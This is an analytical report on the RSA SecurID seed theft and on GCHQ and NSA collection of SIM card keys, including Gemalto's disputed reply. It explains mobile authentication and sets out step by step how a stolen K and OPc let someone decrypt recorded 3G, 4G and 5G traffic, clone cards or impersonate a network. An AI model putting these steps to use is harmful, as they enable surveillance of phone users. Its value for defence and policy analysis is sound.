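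RSA's own count hardly changed. Coviello testified in October that the company knew of only one attack on another organisation in which stolen information had been a factor, and that the organisation had reported the attack as unsuccessful. ITWeb's *Living in a state of compromise* (2011) reports that Heiser told a London conference a week later that RSA knew of no other successful attacks. In June, Coviello had not ruled out that other attacks would come to light, according to AFP's *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011).

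These statements are probably honest, but RSA was not well placed to know whether they were true. It would learn of a misused seed only if a customer noticed and reported it. The customer might not notice, because its server would record an ordinary login by an employee. A contractor that did notice would have reasons to keep quiet.

Alexander's statement of 27 March 2012 conflicts with RSA's account. He described at least one US defence contractor as the victim of "actors wielding counterfeit credentials", which could simply mean Lockheed Martin. But he also said that, soon after the theft, intruders had used the stolen data to breach the systems of "some non-DoD users" (organisations outside the Department of Defense). That suggests more than one victim and more than an unsuccessful attempt. Alexander may have known of cases that the victims never reported to RSA. He may also have been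 using "breached" for any unauthorised entry, including the one at Lockheed Martin, and his description of the stolen data gives reason to doubt that he chose his words carefully. He reported no related intrusions at the Defense Department, which had replaced all its RSA tokens.

The firmest evidence of misuse is therefore one confirmed attack and one plausible report from L-3. There could have been more attacks, but there is no good public evidence of how many.

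### Who did it

RSA blamed a state without naming it. At the London conference in October, Coviello said two groups from one nation had carried out the attack together. Dark Reading's *RSA Pins SecurID Attacks On Nation State* (2011) quotes him as saying that one group was very visible and the other less so. RSA believed the visible group was a distraction while the other broke in, according to Silicon UK's *RSA Says SecurID Was Hacked By A ‘Nation State’*. The company blamed a state because of the skill and resources the attack required. But Coviello also said RSA lacked the forensic evidence to attribute the attack, according to iTnews' *RSA attacked by two groups*.

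The skill shown in the attack is weak evidence that a state was behind it. Wanner (2011), in *RSA/EMC*, a commentary for the SANS security institute, found very little in RSA's account that was particularly sophisticated. F-Secure thought the Flash exploit was advanced, but not the email or the backdoor. Graham Cluley of Sophos found it "very odd" to accuse a country without naming it, and had seen nothing to convince him that a state had to be involved. He agreed, however, that another country would have a motive for attacking a military contractor.

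A better argument is that ordinary criminals with the keys to millions of tokens would probably have gone after banks, many of which used SecurID, but the only confirmed target was a weapons manufacturer. This suggests espionage, although it does not show who was responsible.

The technical clues pointed to China. Krebs obtained a list of internet domains used by the attackers from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. One domain contained the letters "prc", which could stand for the People's Republic of China or could be a deliberate false clue. Many of the others ran through ChangeIP, a service that lets users repeatedly change the internet address a domain points to. Its founder, Sam Norris, told Krebs that the account holders had logged in from Chinese addresses 99% of the time. After Norris closed the accounts, the holder of the "prc" domain wrote to him repeatedly to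 ask for it back. The backdoor on the RSA employee's machine communicated with another domain on the list, mincesur.com. Earlier espionage attacks had used that domain, and investigators had associated it with Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

Attackers can route their traffic through machines in any country, as Krebs pointed out, so Chinese addresses do not prove that these attackers were in China. In August, researchers at Dell SecureWorks traced malware from the attack to a network in Shanghai, but they too said they could not identify the people behind it.

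Alexander appears to have been the first senior American official to publicly link China to the theft, at the Senate hearing of 27 March 2012. The chairman, Carl Levin, asked for examples of technology stolen in China's campaign of industrial espionage (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). Alexander replied that the Chinese were stealing a great deal from defence companies, declined to give specifics, and then cited the theft from RSA as a well-known case. Breaking Defense reported this as confirmation that China was responsible. That is a fair reading, but Alexander did not say so directly, and his written statement of the same day attributed the theft only to "sophisticated cyber intruders".

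Alexander offered no evidence either, but he also directed the National Security Agency and may have had intelligence that settled the matter. China is the most likely culprit based on the public evidence, but that evidence is limited to circumstantial clues and the word of an official who could not reveal his sources.

### Robbing the maker to reach its customers

In August 2011, F-Secure set out the prevailing theory that a state wanted military secrets from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, could not get past their SecurID logins, and so broke into RSA to obtain what it needed. No public evidence shows that the attackers had first tried the contractors and failed. F-Secure also claimed that they went on to break into the contractors, which goes beyond what Lockheed Martin and RSA reported. But the central idea, that the attackers used RSA to reach other targets, agrees with RSA's own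 view of the motive. Coviello told Congress that attackers were increasingly using one organisation to get at another, and warned the London conference that a state with no interest in a company "might use you to go after someone else".

Stealing seeds from their maker appeals to a thief because the maker may be easier to rob than the target. Lockheed Martin could train its staff, guard its login server and watch its network, and it seems to have watched its network well. But it could not stop an RSA employee from opening a file from the junk folder, and it did not control how RSA stored its copies of the seeds, which were as useful to a thief as Lockheed Martin's own. Sophos therefore advised companies choosing a login system to ask which materials must stay secret and where they are kept, because a third party that holds them can provide a way into the whole system.

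Attackers also have reason to put more effort into the maker than into any one customer, because a break-in at a contractor yields only that contractor's seeds, whereas RSA may have had those of thousands of organisations. Alexander told the Senate that some attackers were paying particular attention to companies that make security products. He also mentioned attacks in 2011 on issuers of digital certificates, which are used to verify the identity of websites. An intruder who can make an issuer sign false certificates can impersonate websites, even though the issuer does not hold their private keys.

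RSA could have made the route much harder. Wanner recommended separating servers that hold sensitive data from employees' computers and controlling access to them as strictly as access from the internet. A reader replied that this would not have been enough, because the intruders had taken over administrators' machines, and a firewall has to let administrators through. Even a two-factor login may not help if an intruder controls the administrator's computer. The reader preferred an air gap, in which the sensitive machine has no network connection and somebody has to carry data to it by hand.

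One of Schneier's readers estimated that if RSA had kept its backup copies of the seeds in a bank vault, fetching a customer's records would have taken about a day, or longer if the request came just before a holiday weekend.

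## What a SIM key protects and what a thief can do with it

A thief who steals a SIM key can decrypt radio signals recorded months earlier, because the phone and the network use that key both for identification and to produce the keys that encrypt calls, texts and data between the phone and the tower. A stolen SecurID seed lets a thief log in as an employee, but it reveals nothing about what the employee did before the theft.

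According to The Intercept (2015), the designers of the SIM card wanted to ensure correct billing and prevent fraud, which was widespread in the early days of mobile phones, and did not design the card to keep conversations private.

### How 2G uses the key

In 2G (GSM) networks, the operator keeps its copy of Ki in a part of the subscriber server called the authentication centre. A phone connects through a challenge-response exchange that also produces an encryption key.

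1. The phone identifies itself with its IMSI or with a temporary number that stands for it, and the operator looks up the matching Ki.
2. The operator picks a 128-bit random number, RAND. From Ki and RAND it computes a 32-bit answer, SRES = A3(Ki, RAND), and a 64-bit encryption key, Kc = A8(Ki, RAND).
3. The tower sends RAND to the phone. The SIM card computes the same two values, and the phone returns SRES for the network to check.
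4. The phone and the tower encrypt their traffic with Kc, using one of a family of ciphers called A5.

A3 and A8 are functions that each operator can choose for itself. When a customer travels abroad, the foreign network doesn't need Ki. The home operator sends it ready-made sets of RAND, SRES and Kc, as described in 3GPP's *3 Subscriber identity authentication*. (3GPP is the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks.)

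Kc is never sent over the air between phone and tower, but RAND is, unencrypted. A thief who has Ki, knows the operator's A8 function and has recorded RAND can compute Kc and decrypt the connection, whether during the call or years later.

In 2G, however, an eavesdropper can often listen to calls without Ki. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, listed the weaknesses in *On cellular encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, 2013). A good PC can decrypt most calls that use A5/1, the usual cipher, even from a recording. A5/2, a deliberately weakened version, can be broken in real time and uses the same Kc, so an attacker can briefly switch a phone to A5/2, recover the key and switch it back. An attacker can also set up a false tower and turn encryption off, because a 2G phone cannot check that a tower is genuine. The original function for A3 and A8, COMP128, was so weak that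 an attacker could extract Ki from a card with as few as eight queries.

Intelligence agencies also knew about these weaknesses. According to a leaked document mentioned by Schneier (2014) in *NSA Hacking of Cell Phone Networks*, the NSA could process A5/1 in real time. Schneier also points out that GSM encryption protects a call only between the phone and the tower, so a spy inside the operator's network does not need to decrypt anything.

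Stolen keys therefore made it easier to listen to 2G calls. They also worked where the operator had moved to the stronger A5/3 cipher, because the thief computes Kc the same way whichever cipher uses it.

### What changed from 3G onwards

The 3G standard introduced authentication and key agreement (AKA), an exchange in which the network also proves its identity to the phone. 4G and 5G build on this exchange. These standards call the permanent key K, but it has the same role as Ki.

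3GPP (2022) specifies the calculation. For each authentication, the operator picks a new RAND and takes the next value of a 48-bit sequence number, SQN, which it keeps for each subscriber. It also uses a 16-bit management field, AMF. It then computes five values:

- MAC = f1(K, SQN, RAND, AMF), a 64-bit tag that proves the challenge came from someone who knows K.
- XRES = f2(K, RAND), the answer the phone should give.
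- CK = f3(K, RAND), a 128-bit encryption key.
- IK = f4(K, RAND), a 128-bit key that protects control messages against alteration.
- AK = f5(K, RAND), a 48-bit mask for the sequence number.

The network sends the phone RAND and a 128-bit authentication token, AUTN, which consists of SQN ⊕ AK, AMF and MAC. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which combines two strings of bits and can be undone by applying the same string again. AK masks SQN because a visible, steadily rising number could help a stranger track the phone.

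The SIM card computes AK, removes the mask from SQN and checks the MAC, which a false tower can't compute without K. The card then checks that SQN is new enough, which prevents anyone from replaying an old challenge. If both checks succeed, the card computes its answer, RES, along with CK and IK. The network compares RES with XRES.

3G encrypts traffic directly with CK. 4G and 5G derive a longer series of keys from CK and IK, with separate keys for control messages and for the subscriber's data (gdelugre, 2018, *3gpp ota security evolution*).

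### The operator constant

Operators can choose their own functions f1 to f5. For those that don't want to design any, 3GPP offers a ready-made set called MILENAGE, which uses the AES cipher with K as the key. It also uses a 128-bit constant, OP, which each operator chooses for itself. Each card has its own value computed from OP:

OPc = OP ⊕ E(K, OP),

where E(K, OP) is the result of encrypting OP with AES under the key K. MILENAGE mixes OPc into every calculation, so a thief who has only K cannot run f1 to f5. The thief also needs either the card's OPc or the operator's OP, from which anyone with K can compute OPc.

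This helps, but the designers did not rely on it. 3GPP's *Specification of the MILENAGE algorithm set* (2025) describes the functions as secure whether or not OP is public, and a secret OP as "one more hurdle in the attacker's path". That assumes K is still secret. The specification recommends storing only OPc on the cards, because an attacker who took apart one card containing OP could publish the constant that all the others use. Deriving OP from OPc should be difficult even for someone with many pairs of OPc and K.

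Whether a key thief also gets OPc depends on where the theft happens. The card factory has to write OPc into each card, and the operator needs it to check each answer, so both have OPc or OP in their systems. A key file sent from the factory to the operator could omit OPc, since the operator can calculate it.

If an operator uses its own secret functions, a thief has to obtain them as well as the key, from a card, the card maker or the operator. Green thought it very hard to keep such algorithms secret, and COMP128 had leaked. But a leak from one operator would not help a thief against another that uses different functions.

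A longer key does not help against theft, because a thief can copy 256 bits as easily as 128. 3GPP now allows K to be 256 bits long, and in January 2026 ETSI published the *Specification of the MILENAGE-256 algorithm set* for keys of that length.

### Gemalto's claim about 3G and 4G

The 2015 reports of key theft centred on Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards. On 25 February, six days after The Intercept's story, Gemalto (2015) announced that stolen keys would let the agencies spy only on 2G networks. It reasoned that someone with the key of a 3G or 4G card could not connect to the network and so could not spy on communications, and it concluded that these cards "could not be affected by the described attack".

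An eavesdropper, though, can use a stolen key without connecting to the network. Suppose the operator uses MILENAGE, and somebody with an antenna records a phone's authentication and the traffic that follows, and later obtains the card's K and OPc. The eavesdropper can then proceed as follows.

1. Compute AK from K, OPc and the recorded RAND. The first 48 bits of the recorded AUTN are SQN ⊕ AK, so applying the mask again reveals SQN.
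2. Compute the MAC from SQN, RAND and AMF, and compare it with the last 64 bits of AUTN. A match confirms that K and OPc belong to this phone.
3. Compute CK and IK.
4. For a 3G connection, decrypt the traffic with CK. The cipher also needs a message counter, the direction of travel and a channel number, none of which is secret.
5. For a 4G connection, compute the next key, K_ASME, from CK, IK, the network's identity and SQN ⊕ AK. The tower broadcasts the network's identity, and SQN ⊕ AK is in the recording. K_ASME and a message counter then give the key from which the phone and tower derive their traffic keys.

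The first three steps take five AES encryptions, a negligible amount of work for any computer. None of the later steps needs another secret.

The same method works for 5G. 3GPP's *A.2 KAUSF derivation function* derives the first key in the 5G series from CK, IK, the network's name and, again, SQN ⊕ AK. *A.6 KSEAF derivation function* then derives the next key from only that key and the network's name. A later step adds the subscriber's permanent identity, which a stolen key record would normally include.

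The second step also lets the thief find the right key in a large collection. A phone often identifies itself by a temporary number, and a 5G phone can encrypt its permanent identity, so the recording may not show whose phone it is. The thief can still try every stolen key, and the matching record then reveals the subscriber's identity. A wrong key has a 1 in 2^64 chance of producing the right MAC, so a search of a billion keys has about a 1 in 18 billion chance of a false match. In 2G, the thief can test keys against the recorded SRES, which has only 32 bits. About one search in 4,300 produces a false match if the collection holds a million keys, and checking a second recorded authentication removes nearly all doubt.

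To decrypt a call, the eavesdropper must have been within radio range, although Green notes that recording only the tower's side of the conversation is enough. The recording must also contain the authentication that produced the current keys. Networks do not authenticate a phone before every call, so someone who starts recording between authentications may have to wait for the next RAND. If the network sends that RAND over a connection already encrypted with the old keys, the eavesdropper has to wait longer.

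Gemalto's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about 3G and 4G. It would hold for thieves who got K without OPc, or who did not know the operator's functions. Gemalto recommended custom algorithms for each operator as an additional protection, but its claim covered all 3G and 4G cards. Gemalto also referred to the "additional encryption" in these networks, which is better than 2G's but still uses keys derived from K.

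Cryptographers reached almost the opposite conclusion to Gemalto's. Green told The Intercept that there were other ways around 2G security, but that for 3G and 4G "getting those keys would be essential". According to his 2013 article, the best attack on KASUMI, the cipher used in 3G, recovered a key in under two hours but only in highly unrealistic conditions. An eavesdropper who has K only has to listen. One without it could instead jam the 3G or 4G signal to push a phone down to 2G, but jamming is an active attack that the target might detect.

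Nearly two years before the Gemalto story, Green had also written that both the 2G and 3G exchanges allow someone who obtains the permanent key to decrypt calls recorded months or years earlier. Christopher Soghoian, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, compared this to a time machine, because an agency could listen to conversations from before it had any interest in the speaker. Schneier wrote in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys* that people were still working out what the theft meant, but that it seemed to give the agencies access to voice and data from all phones using the cards.

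Gemalto also played down the danger to 2G customers, arguing that most cards in the affected countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. A short life limits how long a thief can listen live or use a clone, but it does not protect calls recorded while the card was in use. As Sophos noted, even the keys of discarded cards remain valuable for intelligence.

### Cloning a card or posing as the network

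To clone a SIM card, the thief needs the key (Ki), the subscriber's IMSI, and a programmable card or software that runs the operator's functions. From 3G onwards, the clone also needs OPc if the operator uses MILENAGE. In a 2015 Sophos article, Paul Ducklin was not certain whether Ki alone would be enough, and correctly suspected that a clone might need more.

The sequence number does not stop a clone. The card checks it to protect the subscriber against false networks, and the thief can program the clone to skip this check. The network receives only the answer, RES, which the clone computes correctly. But cloning is easier to notice than eavesdropping. The network sends incoming calls to whichever phone registered most recently, so the real subscriber may stop receiving them.

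In 2G, a thief can pose as the network without a key. From 3G onwards, the thief needs K, OPc and a sequence number that the card will accept. If the thief has recorded a recent authentication, they can use step 1 above to find the last sequence number used, and the card will accept a slightly higher one.

Even without a recording, the thief can get the sequence number from the card. 3GPP has a procedure for when the operator's and card's counters no longer match. If a challenge has a correct MAC but an old sequence number, the card reports a synchronisation failure and sends back its own counter, masked with another value computed from K and RAND. The thief can also compute that value, so they can unmask the counter and send a new challenge with a higher number. The card then accepts the false tower as genuine. It may then reject the real operator's next challenge as out of date, but the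 same procedure, which also runs in normal use, corrects this.

4G and 5G tie their keys to the identity of the network the phone is using. This stops one network from passing off its keys as another's, but it does not hinder the thief, whose false tower can broadcast the real network's name. The thief has to transmit near the phone, so is more likely to be detected than an eavesdropper, but can also relay the phone's traffic to the real network and alter it on the way.

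| Attack with a stolen key | What else it requires in 2G | What else it requires in 3G, 4G and 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting recorded traffic | Radio recording that includes RAND; the operator's A8 function. Often possible without the key | Radio recording that includes RAND and, for 4G and 5G, AUTN; OPc; the operator's functions |
| Listening live | A receiver near the phone or tower; the A8 function. Often possible without the key | A receiver near the phone or tower; OPc; the operator's functions |
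| Cloning the SIM card | IMSI; the A3 and A8 functions | IMSI; OPc; the operator's functions |
| Posing as the network | A transmitter near the phone. No key needed | A transmitter near the phone; OPc; the operator's functions; a usable sequence number |

OPc appears in the last column because most public analysis assumes MILENAGE. An operator that uses its own functions may have a different constant or none.

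In every generation of mobile network, the SIM key opens only the encryption that the network provides. Ordinary calls and text messages have no other protection, but many apps and websites also encrypt data between the phone and a server or another phone. A thief who decrypts the radio link cannot read that data with the SIM key, which is why The Intercept recommended such apps to its readers.

### Forward secrecy

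The thief can decrypt old recordings because K and the recorded messages together determine every key later derived from K. A system has forward secrecy if someone who steals the permanent key still cannot decrypt earlier conversations. This requires the two sides to use a temporary secret that they never send and that they destroy afterwards.

The usual method is a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The phone and the network use a publicly known number, g, in a special kind of arithmetic. The phone picks a random secret a and sends g^a, while the network picks a random secret b and sends g^b. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, so both get g^(ab), which they use to make the encryption key. An eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b but cannot feasibly work out g^(ab) from them with an ordinary computer. After the call, both sides delete a, b and the encryption key.

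The permanent key, K, is still needed to prevent an attacker from standing between the phone and the network and carrying out a separate exchange with each. A MAC made with a key derived from K shows each side that the number it received came from the other. But an eavesdropper who has K can no longer use it to reconstruct the conversation.

By 2015, web browsers and sites such as Google already used forward secrecy, but mobile networks did not. In March 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards in numbered documents called RFCs, issued a forward secrecy extension for mobile networks as RFC 9678. The RFC, *Forward Secrecy Extension to the Improved Extensible Authentication Protocol Method* (Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson, 2025), cites The Intercept's story as part of the background. Its three authors work for Ericsson, which makes mobile network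 equipment.

They describe the effects of a stolen key on 5G without forward secrecy as "devastating". The thief can decrypt recorded 5G traffic, passively eavesdrop on all future traffic, and impersonate either the phone or the network. This contradicts Gemalto's reasoning, even though 5G is newer than the networks in its statement.

### How RFC 9678 works

5G has two standard ways to authenticate a phone, 5G AKA and EAP-AKA', and both use the functions f1 to f5. Phones and the networks they connect to must support both methods, according to 3GPP's *6.1 Primary authentication and key agreement*, and the subscriber's home operator decides which to use. RFC 9678 extends only EAP-AKA'.

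The network adds a temporary Diffie-Hellman public key, the equivalent of g^b, to its usual challenge. A phone that supports the extension replies with its own temporary public key. Both then compute a shared secret, S. In outline, the key for the connection changes from

F(IK', CK', identity)

to

F(IK', CK', S, identity),

where F is a public function that derives keys, and CK' and IK' are versions of CK and IK tied to the network's name. A thief with K can still compute CK' and IK' from a recording, but not S.

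The phone's processor does the Diffie-Hellman calculation and the SIM card does the same work as before, so operators do not have to issue new cards. The old objection that SIM cards are too slow for public-key arithmetic therefore does not apply. The exchange also takes no additional rounds of messages.

Even with the extension, a thief with K can still clone the card. The thief can also pose as the network, replace its temporary public key and produce a valid MAC for the false one. But this attack requires the thief to stand between the phone and the network during the authentication and the traffic that follows, rather than just listen and record. Doing this to millions of phones would be far more expensive than passive surveillance and much easier to detect. Even then, earlier conversations stay protected if both sides deleted their temporary secrets. The operator must also protect the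 resulting keys when it moves them between its own machines, or a spy could steal them there.

The extension is optional. An older phone ignores the additional fields, and the operator decides whether to let it connect without forward secrecy or refuse the connection. Arkko and colleagues recommend eventually phasing out the versions without forward secrecy. No mobile operator appears to have announced that it uses the extension.

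### What a quantum computer would change

RFC 9678 uses Diffie-Hellman on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could recover S from the two temporary public keys in a recording of the connection. It could not recover CK' and IK', which come from symmetric functions, so an attacker would need both a quantum computer and the stolen K to decrypt the connection. The extension is still worth having, because a thief with K and OPc can decrypt today's 5G connections on an ordinary laptop.

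A quantum computer would threaten only secrecy, because authentication uses only symmetric keys. But an agency that stored both recordings and stolen keys could decrypt the recordings once such a computer existed.

The IETF is working on replacements. *PQ KEMs in EAP-AKA prime* (Reddy and Banerjee, 2025) proposed using a key encapsulation mechanism, in which one side sends a fresh public key and the other uses it to send back a random secret that only the first can decrypt. It uses ML-KEM, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An IETF working group adopted the idea and released a new version in March 2026, *Post-Quantum Key Encapsulation Mechanisms (PQ KEMs) in EAP-AKA prime* (Reddy and Banerjee, 2026), which was still a draft. A second draft, *Enhancing Security in EAP-AKA' with Hybrid Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Banerjee and Reddy, 2026), combines traditional and quantum-resistant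 methods. There is no public sign that any operator has deployed either proposal.

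## How GCHQ and the NSA collected SIM keys, and Gemalto's reply

Most mobile operators buy SIM cards with the keys already inside. A specialist company makes the cards and personalises them at the factory, giving each card its identity and its secret key (Ki). It then sends the operator copies of the keys. GCHQ's best-documented method of collecting SIM keys was to intercept them as companies sent them to each other.

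### How key files travel

Card makers ship SIM cards to operators in bulk and separately send a file containing every card's key. In 2011 Gemalto sent 450,000 cards from its plant in Mexico to Deutsche Telekom in one shipment, according to records obtained by The Intercept. GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010), an internal paper that Edward Snowden leaked, reproduces the column headings of one intercepted file, which include the IMSI, the phone number, the card's serial number, the key (Ki), and the PINs and unlocking codes. Anyone who can read such a file has the keys already matched to subscribers.

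A card maker could send the file by courier, but email and FTP were more common. GCHQ wrote that the companies often used simple encryption that its specialists could break, and occasionally used none.

Keys were also sent after the first delivery. In April 2010 GCHQ listed the messages containing subscriber data that it had found in a two-week test, and briefly described some of them. Several concerned replacement SIM cards or new activations. One was a query about a new SIM vendor, and another, involving the equipment maker Huawei, was about an inconsistency in a subscriber server. People were evidently putting keys into routine emails, and better encryption of the factory's files would not have protected those keys.

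### The trials of early 2010

A team at GCHQ was already searching intercepted messages for SIM keys by hand. The paper, finished on 27 April 2010, describes an attempt to automate the work to collect more keys. The team tried its software on about three months of intercepted communications, divided into six two-week periods.

| Period | Intercepted items containing keys | Keys matched to an IMSI |
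|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009 to 14 January 2010 | 18 | 7,802 |
| 13 to 28 January | 39 | 8,960 |
| 27 January to 11 February | 42 | 1,809 |
| 10 to 25 February | 50 | 2,348 |
| 24 February to 11 March | 3 | 84,937 |
| 10 to 25 March | 8 | 473 |

The total is 106,329 keys, of which 84,874 (80%) belonged to one Somali operator, Teles. Nearly all of the fifth period's keys belonged to Teles, and the software found them in at most three intercepted items. Most of the remaining 21,000 or so came from two Afghan operators. GCHQ also found keys from Iran, Yemen, Serbia and India, and was surprised to find some from Iceland and Tajikistan.

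GCHQ had no particular interest in Somali operators, and the author thought that an analyst searching by hand would probably have missed the batch. Automated collection picked it up, with the keys of tens of thousands of people, and GCHQ passed it to the NSA, which could use it.

Another leaked slide, GCHQ's *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial*, gives a figure of 300,000 keys for a Somali provider. The Intercept explains the difference by saying GCHQ had nearly 100,000 Somali keys in March and 300,000 by June. That may be right, although the slide's title covers only January to March. The lower figure has better support because the paper breaks it down by operator and period.

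The Intercept also wrote that GCHQ accessed the emails of 130 people in the first period and obtained 85,000 keys in the fifth by mining just six email addresses. In the paper, 130 and six are the numbers of addresses that appeared in messages containing keys. GCHQ had read at least one message connected with each address, but the figures don't show that it searched 130 mailboxes, or that searching six was enough to find the Somali keys.

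In the April test, analysts searching by hand for one Afghan operator's keys found 14 relevant items. The software found 12 items across all operators, including only three of those 14. The intercepted messages therefore contained more subscriber data than either method found alone.

### Partners, "Ki generation" and the millions of keys

The trials produced only a small part of GCHQ's collection. For comparison, the paper charts the keys that GCHQ received by all methods from twelve operators' networks over the same three months. Many of the larger batches came from unnamed partners, which supplied them on request. GCHQ found it difficult to estimate when the partners had collected these keys.

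Other keys came from what GCHQ called "Ki generation". The author warned colleagues not to underestimate a small number of keys, because GCHQ could often use them to generate much larger batches.

This would be impossible if the card makers had chosen every key at random, because knowing a thousand random keys doesn't help anyone predict the next one. The paper does not explain the technique, but most likely some companies calculated their keys by a rule, perhaps from a master secret and the card's number, and GCHQ had worked out the rule from examples. If so, one careless email containing a few keys could expose a whole production run, even if the maker had encrypted the main file properly.

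The Intercept reported that the documents contained statistics for three months of 2010, and that "millions of keys were harvested" in that time. This claim appears to rest on the chart of three-month totals, whose scale runs up to ten million, since the trials involved too few keys (about 106,000) to support it. But the totals also include keys from partners and keys that GCHQ generated.

GCHQ could therefore plausibly have obtained millions of keys, but there is no good evidence that it intercepted millions in transit. Some of the larger batches may still have come from interception. GCHQ noted that analysts working by hand could, at best, find lists of several hundred thousand keys, and its partners may have intercepted theirs too. However, GCHQ concluded that automated interception was unlikely to produce batches as large as those from partners or Ki generation. The source of the keys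 matters little to a subscriber, but it matters to anyone deciding what to fix, because encrypting files in transit doesn't help if the keys are predictable.

The published documents do not support claims that billions of keys were stolen, such as the one in the headline of Schneier's blog post. Electrospaces' *NSA and GCHQ stealing SIM card keys* (2015) argued that nothing showed the agencies had compromised all two billion cards Gemalto made each year, and that the documents did not link the large totals specifically to Gemalto.

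The Intercept reported that by 2009 the NSA could process between 12 and 22 million keys per second. This figure must describe how fast its computers could handle keys rather than how many it was stealing, because even at the lower rate it would get through a year's production from Gemalto in under three minutes.

Electrospaces also argued that the keys were mainly for military operations. Because the keys decrypt only the radio link, an agency that can tap the network's cables does not need them. Nobody can predict who will end up with a particular card, so stolen keys are a poor way to spy on one foreign minister. They are more useful in a war zone, where an agency records many calls and has many targets. Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen feature prominently in the documents, which fits this explanation, although The Intercept pointed out that embassies could use the keys to listen to nearby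 government offices.

Australia's signals intelligence agency may have stolen about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator in 2013, according to earlier reporting by Laura Poitras that The Intercept mentions. That would be 17 times as many as GCHQ found in its six trials.

### The break-in at Gemalto

The claim that GCHQ entered Gemalto's network rests mainly on *CNE access to core mobile networks* (2011), one slide from an internal GCHQ presentation. CNE stands for computer network exploitation, which means hacking. GCHQ reported on the slide that it had "successfully implanted several machines" at Gemalto and believed it had "their entire network". It added that the team that collected SIM keys was working on the data.

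The slide does not state that GCHQ took any keys from Gemalto. The "entire network" might mean the systems that made the cards or only the office computers, and the word "believe" suggests that GCHQ had not checked. The slide is more specific about mobile operators, listing their authentication servers as a source of Ki, its 3G equivalent K, and OTA keys, which operators use to update SIM cards over the air. Taking keys from those servers would be a theft from the verifier's own systems. The Intercept reported that GCHQ had broken into such servers, but the slide gives no number of keys for them either.

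GCHQ called its programme against Gemalto DAPINO GAMMA. According to The Intercept, GCHQ searched employees' private communications with the NSA's X-KEYSCORE system and obtained some employees' Facebook passwords. It noticed an employee in Thailand sending files encrypted with PGP, a strong and widely used program, and noted that he would be "a good place to start" if it wanted to extend the operation. There is no sign that GCHQ decrypted his files.

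GCHQ's *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence Wiki* lists the aims of a workshop on the programme, including getting into Gemalto's French headquarters to reach "core data repositories" and finding internet addresses that could lead into a personalisation centre, for example in Poland. GCHQ also wanted to start targeting Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor.

The available dates do not show whether GCHQ wrote this list before or after the slide. The Intercept dates the operation in France and Poland to 2011, and an archive of the Snowden documents gives the same year for the slide. If the list came later, "their entire network" cannot have included the core repositories or the card factories, but if the slide came later, GCHQ may have reached them after writing the list and before making the slide.

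A list of target sites that GCHQ was compiling in January 2011 suggests that the agency's knowledge of Gemalto was still imperfect. The list includes personalisation centres in Japan, Colombia and Italy, where Gemalto says it had none. The entry for Italy is a note about internet addresses registered to Gemplus, one of the companies that merged to form Gemalto.

GCHQ very probably got into some of Gemalto's computers and may have stolen keys from them, but the published documents contain no evidence that it stole any. News reports often combined the break-in with the interception figures. PBS's *NSA helped British steal cell phone codes, latest Snowden leak reveals* reported that spies entered Gemalto's networks and, "once inside", stole the keys, and then gave 300,000 Somali keys as an example.

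### Gemalto's account

Gemalto replied on 25 February 2015, after a six-day inquiry. It assumed that the documents were genuine and concluded that an operation by GCHQ and the NSA had "probably happened".

Gemalto described two sophisticated intrusions it had detected in 2010. In June, somebody tried to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July, somebody sent a mobile operator emails with a malicious attachment from forged Gemalto addresses. Gemalto said it had informed the operator and the authorities at the time. It also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who regularly dealt with customers. These attacks fit the aims in the GCHQ documents, because anyone looking for key files would naturally target such employees and their contacts at the operators.

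Gemalto said the intruders reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys. It found no breach in the separate networks used to produce SIM cards, bank cards and passports, and therefore ruled out a "massive theft" of keys.

This is the weakest part of the reply, because Gemalto relied on the published documents and on its monitoring systems' records of past attacks, which could not reveal attacks those systems had missed. A week earlier, an executive had told The Intercept that the company's security team could find no trace of the hacks. Ronald Prins, a founder of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, said in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015) that a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment was impossible in the time available. Christopher Soghoian thought that Gemalto had simply asked its security staff which attacks they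 had noticed. Gemalto also had a strong commercial reason to reassure people quickly, because its market value had at one point fallen by half a billion dollars after the story.

Six days was long enough, however, for Gemalto to check its customer list. It said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one. If so, at least 80% of the keys in the trials did not come from its cards. Gemalto did not say how many of the other eight operators' cards it had supplied.

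Gemalto also said that by 2010 it normally used a secure system to send keys to operators, with rare exceptions. The GCHQ paper supports this better than The Intercept's article suggested. The article quoted a footnote in which GCHQ said strong encryption was becoming increasingly common, but left out the next few words, in which GCHQ said large SIM suppliers used it as standard.

Gemalto cited GCHQ's failure to collect keys from Pakistani networks as evidence that secure transfer worked, and confirmed that it had used the secure system with operators there. But GCHQ already had a store of keys from two Pakistani operators, Mobilink and Telenor. These may have been older keys or have come from another supplier's cards. GCHQ was also unsure why its automated search had failed in Pakistan, and thought it might have been monitoring the wrong people. Gemalto did not confirm using the secure system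 with operators in Afghanistan, Iran or Yemen, where the search had succeeded.

In the trials, GCHQ looked for 2G keys and listed 3G keys as future work, which slightly supports Gemalto's mistaken claim that stolen keys could not expose 3G and 4G calls. But the slide about operators' servers mentions both 2G and 3G keys.

### What the 2% figure means

Gemalto's most precise argument came from a table in the GCHQ paper. It said that only 2% of the exchanges of keys, 38 out of 1,719, came from SIM suppliers, and that the other 98% came from groups much more vulnerable to interception. The table gives these figures:

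| Type of organisation | Associations with key traffic |
|---|---|
| Hardware companies | 743 |
| Network operators | 603 |
| Email providers | 298 |
| SIM suppliers | 38 |
| Other or unknown | 37 |

The 1,719 associations are occurrences of email addresses in messages that contained keys, not exchanges of keys. GCHQ sorted the addresses by the organisation in each address and counted how often each type occurred. A message with one key could therefore count for as much as a message with 80,000. The figures do not show who sent the keys or how many came from each type of organisation.

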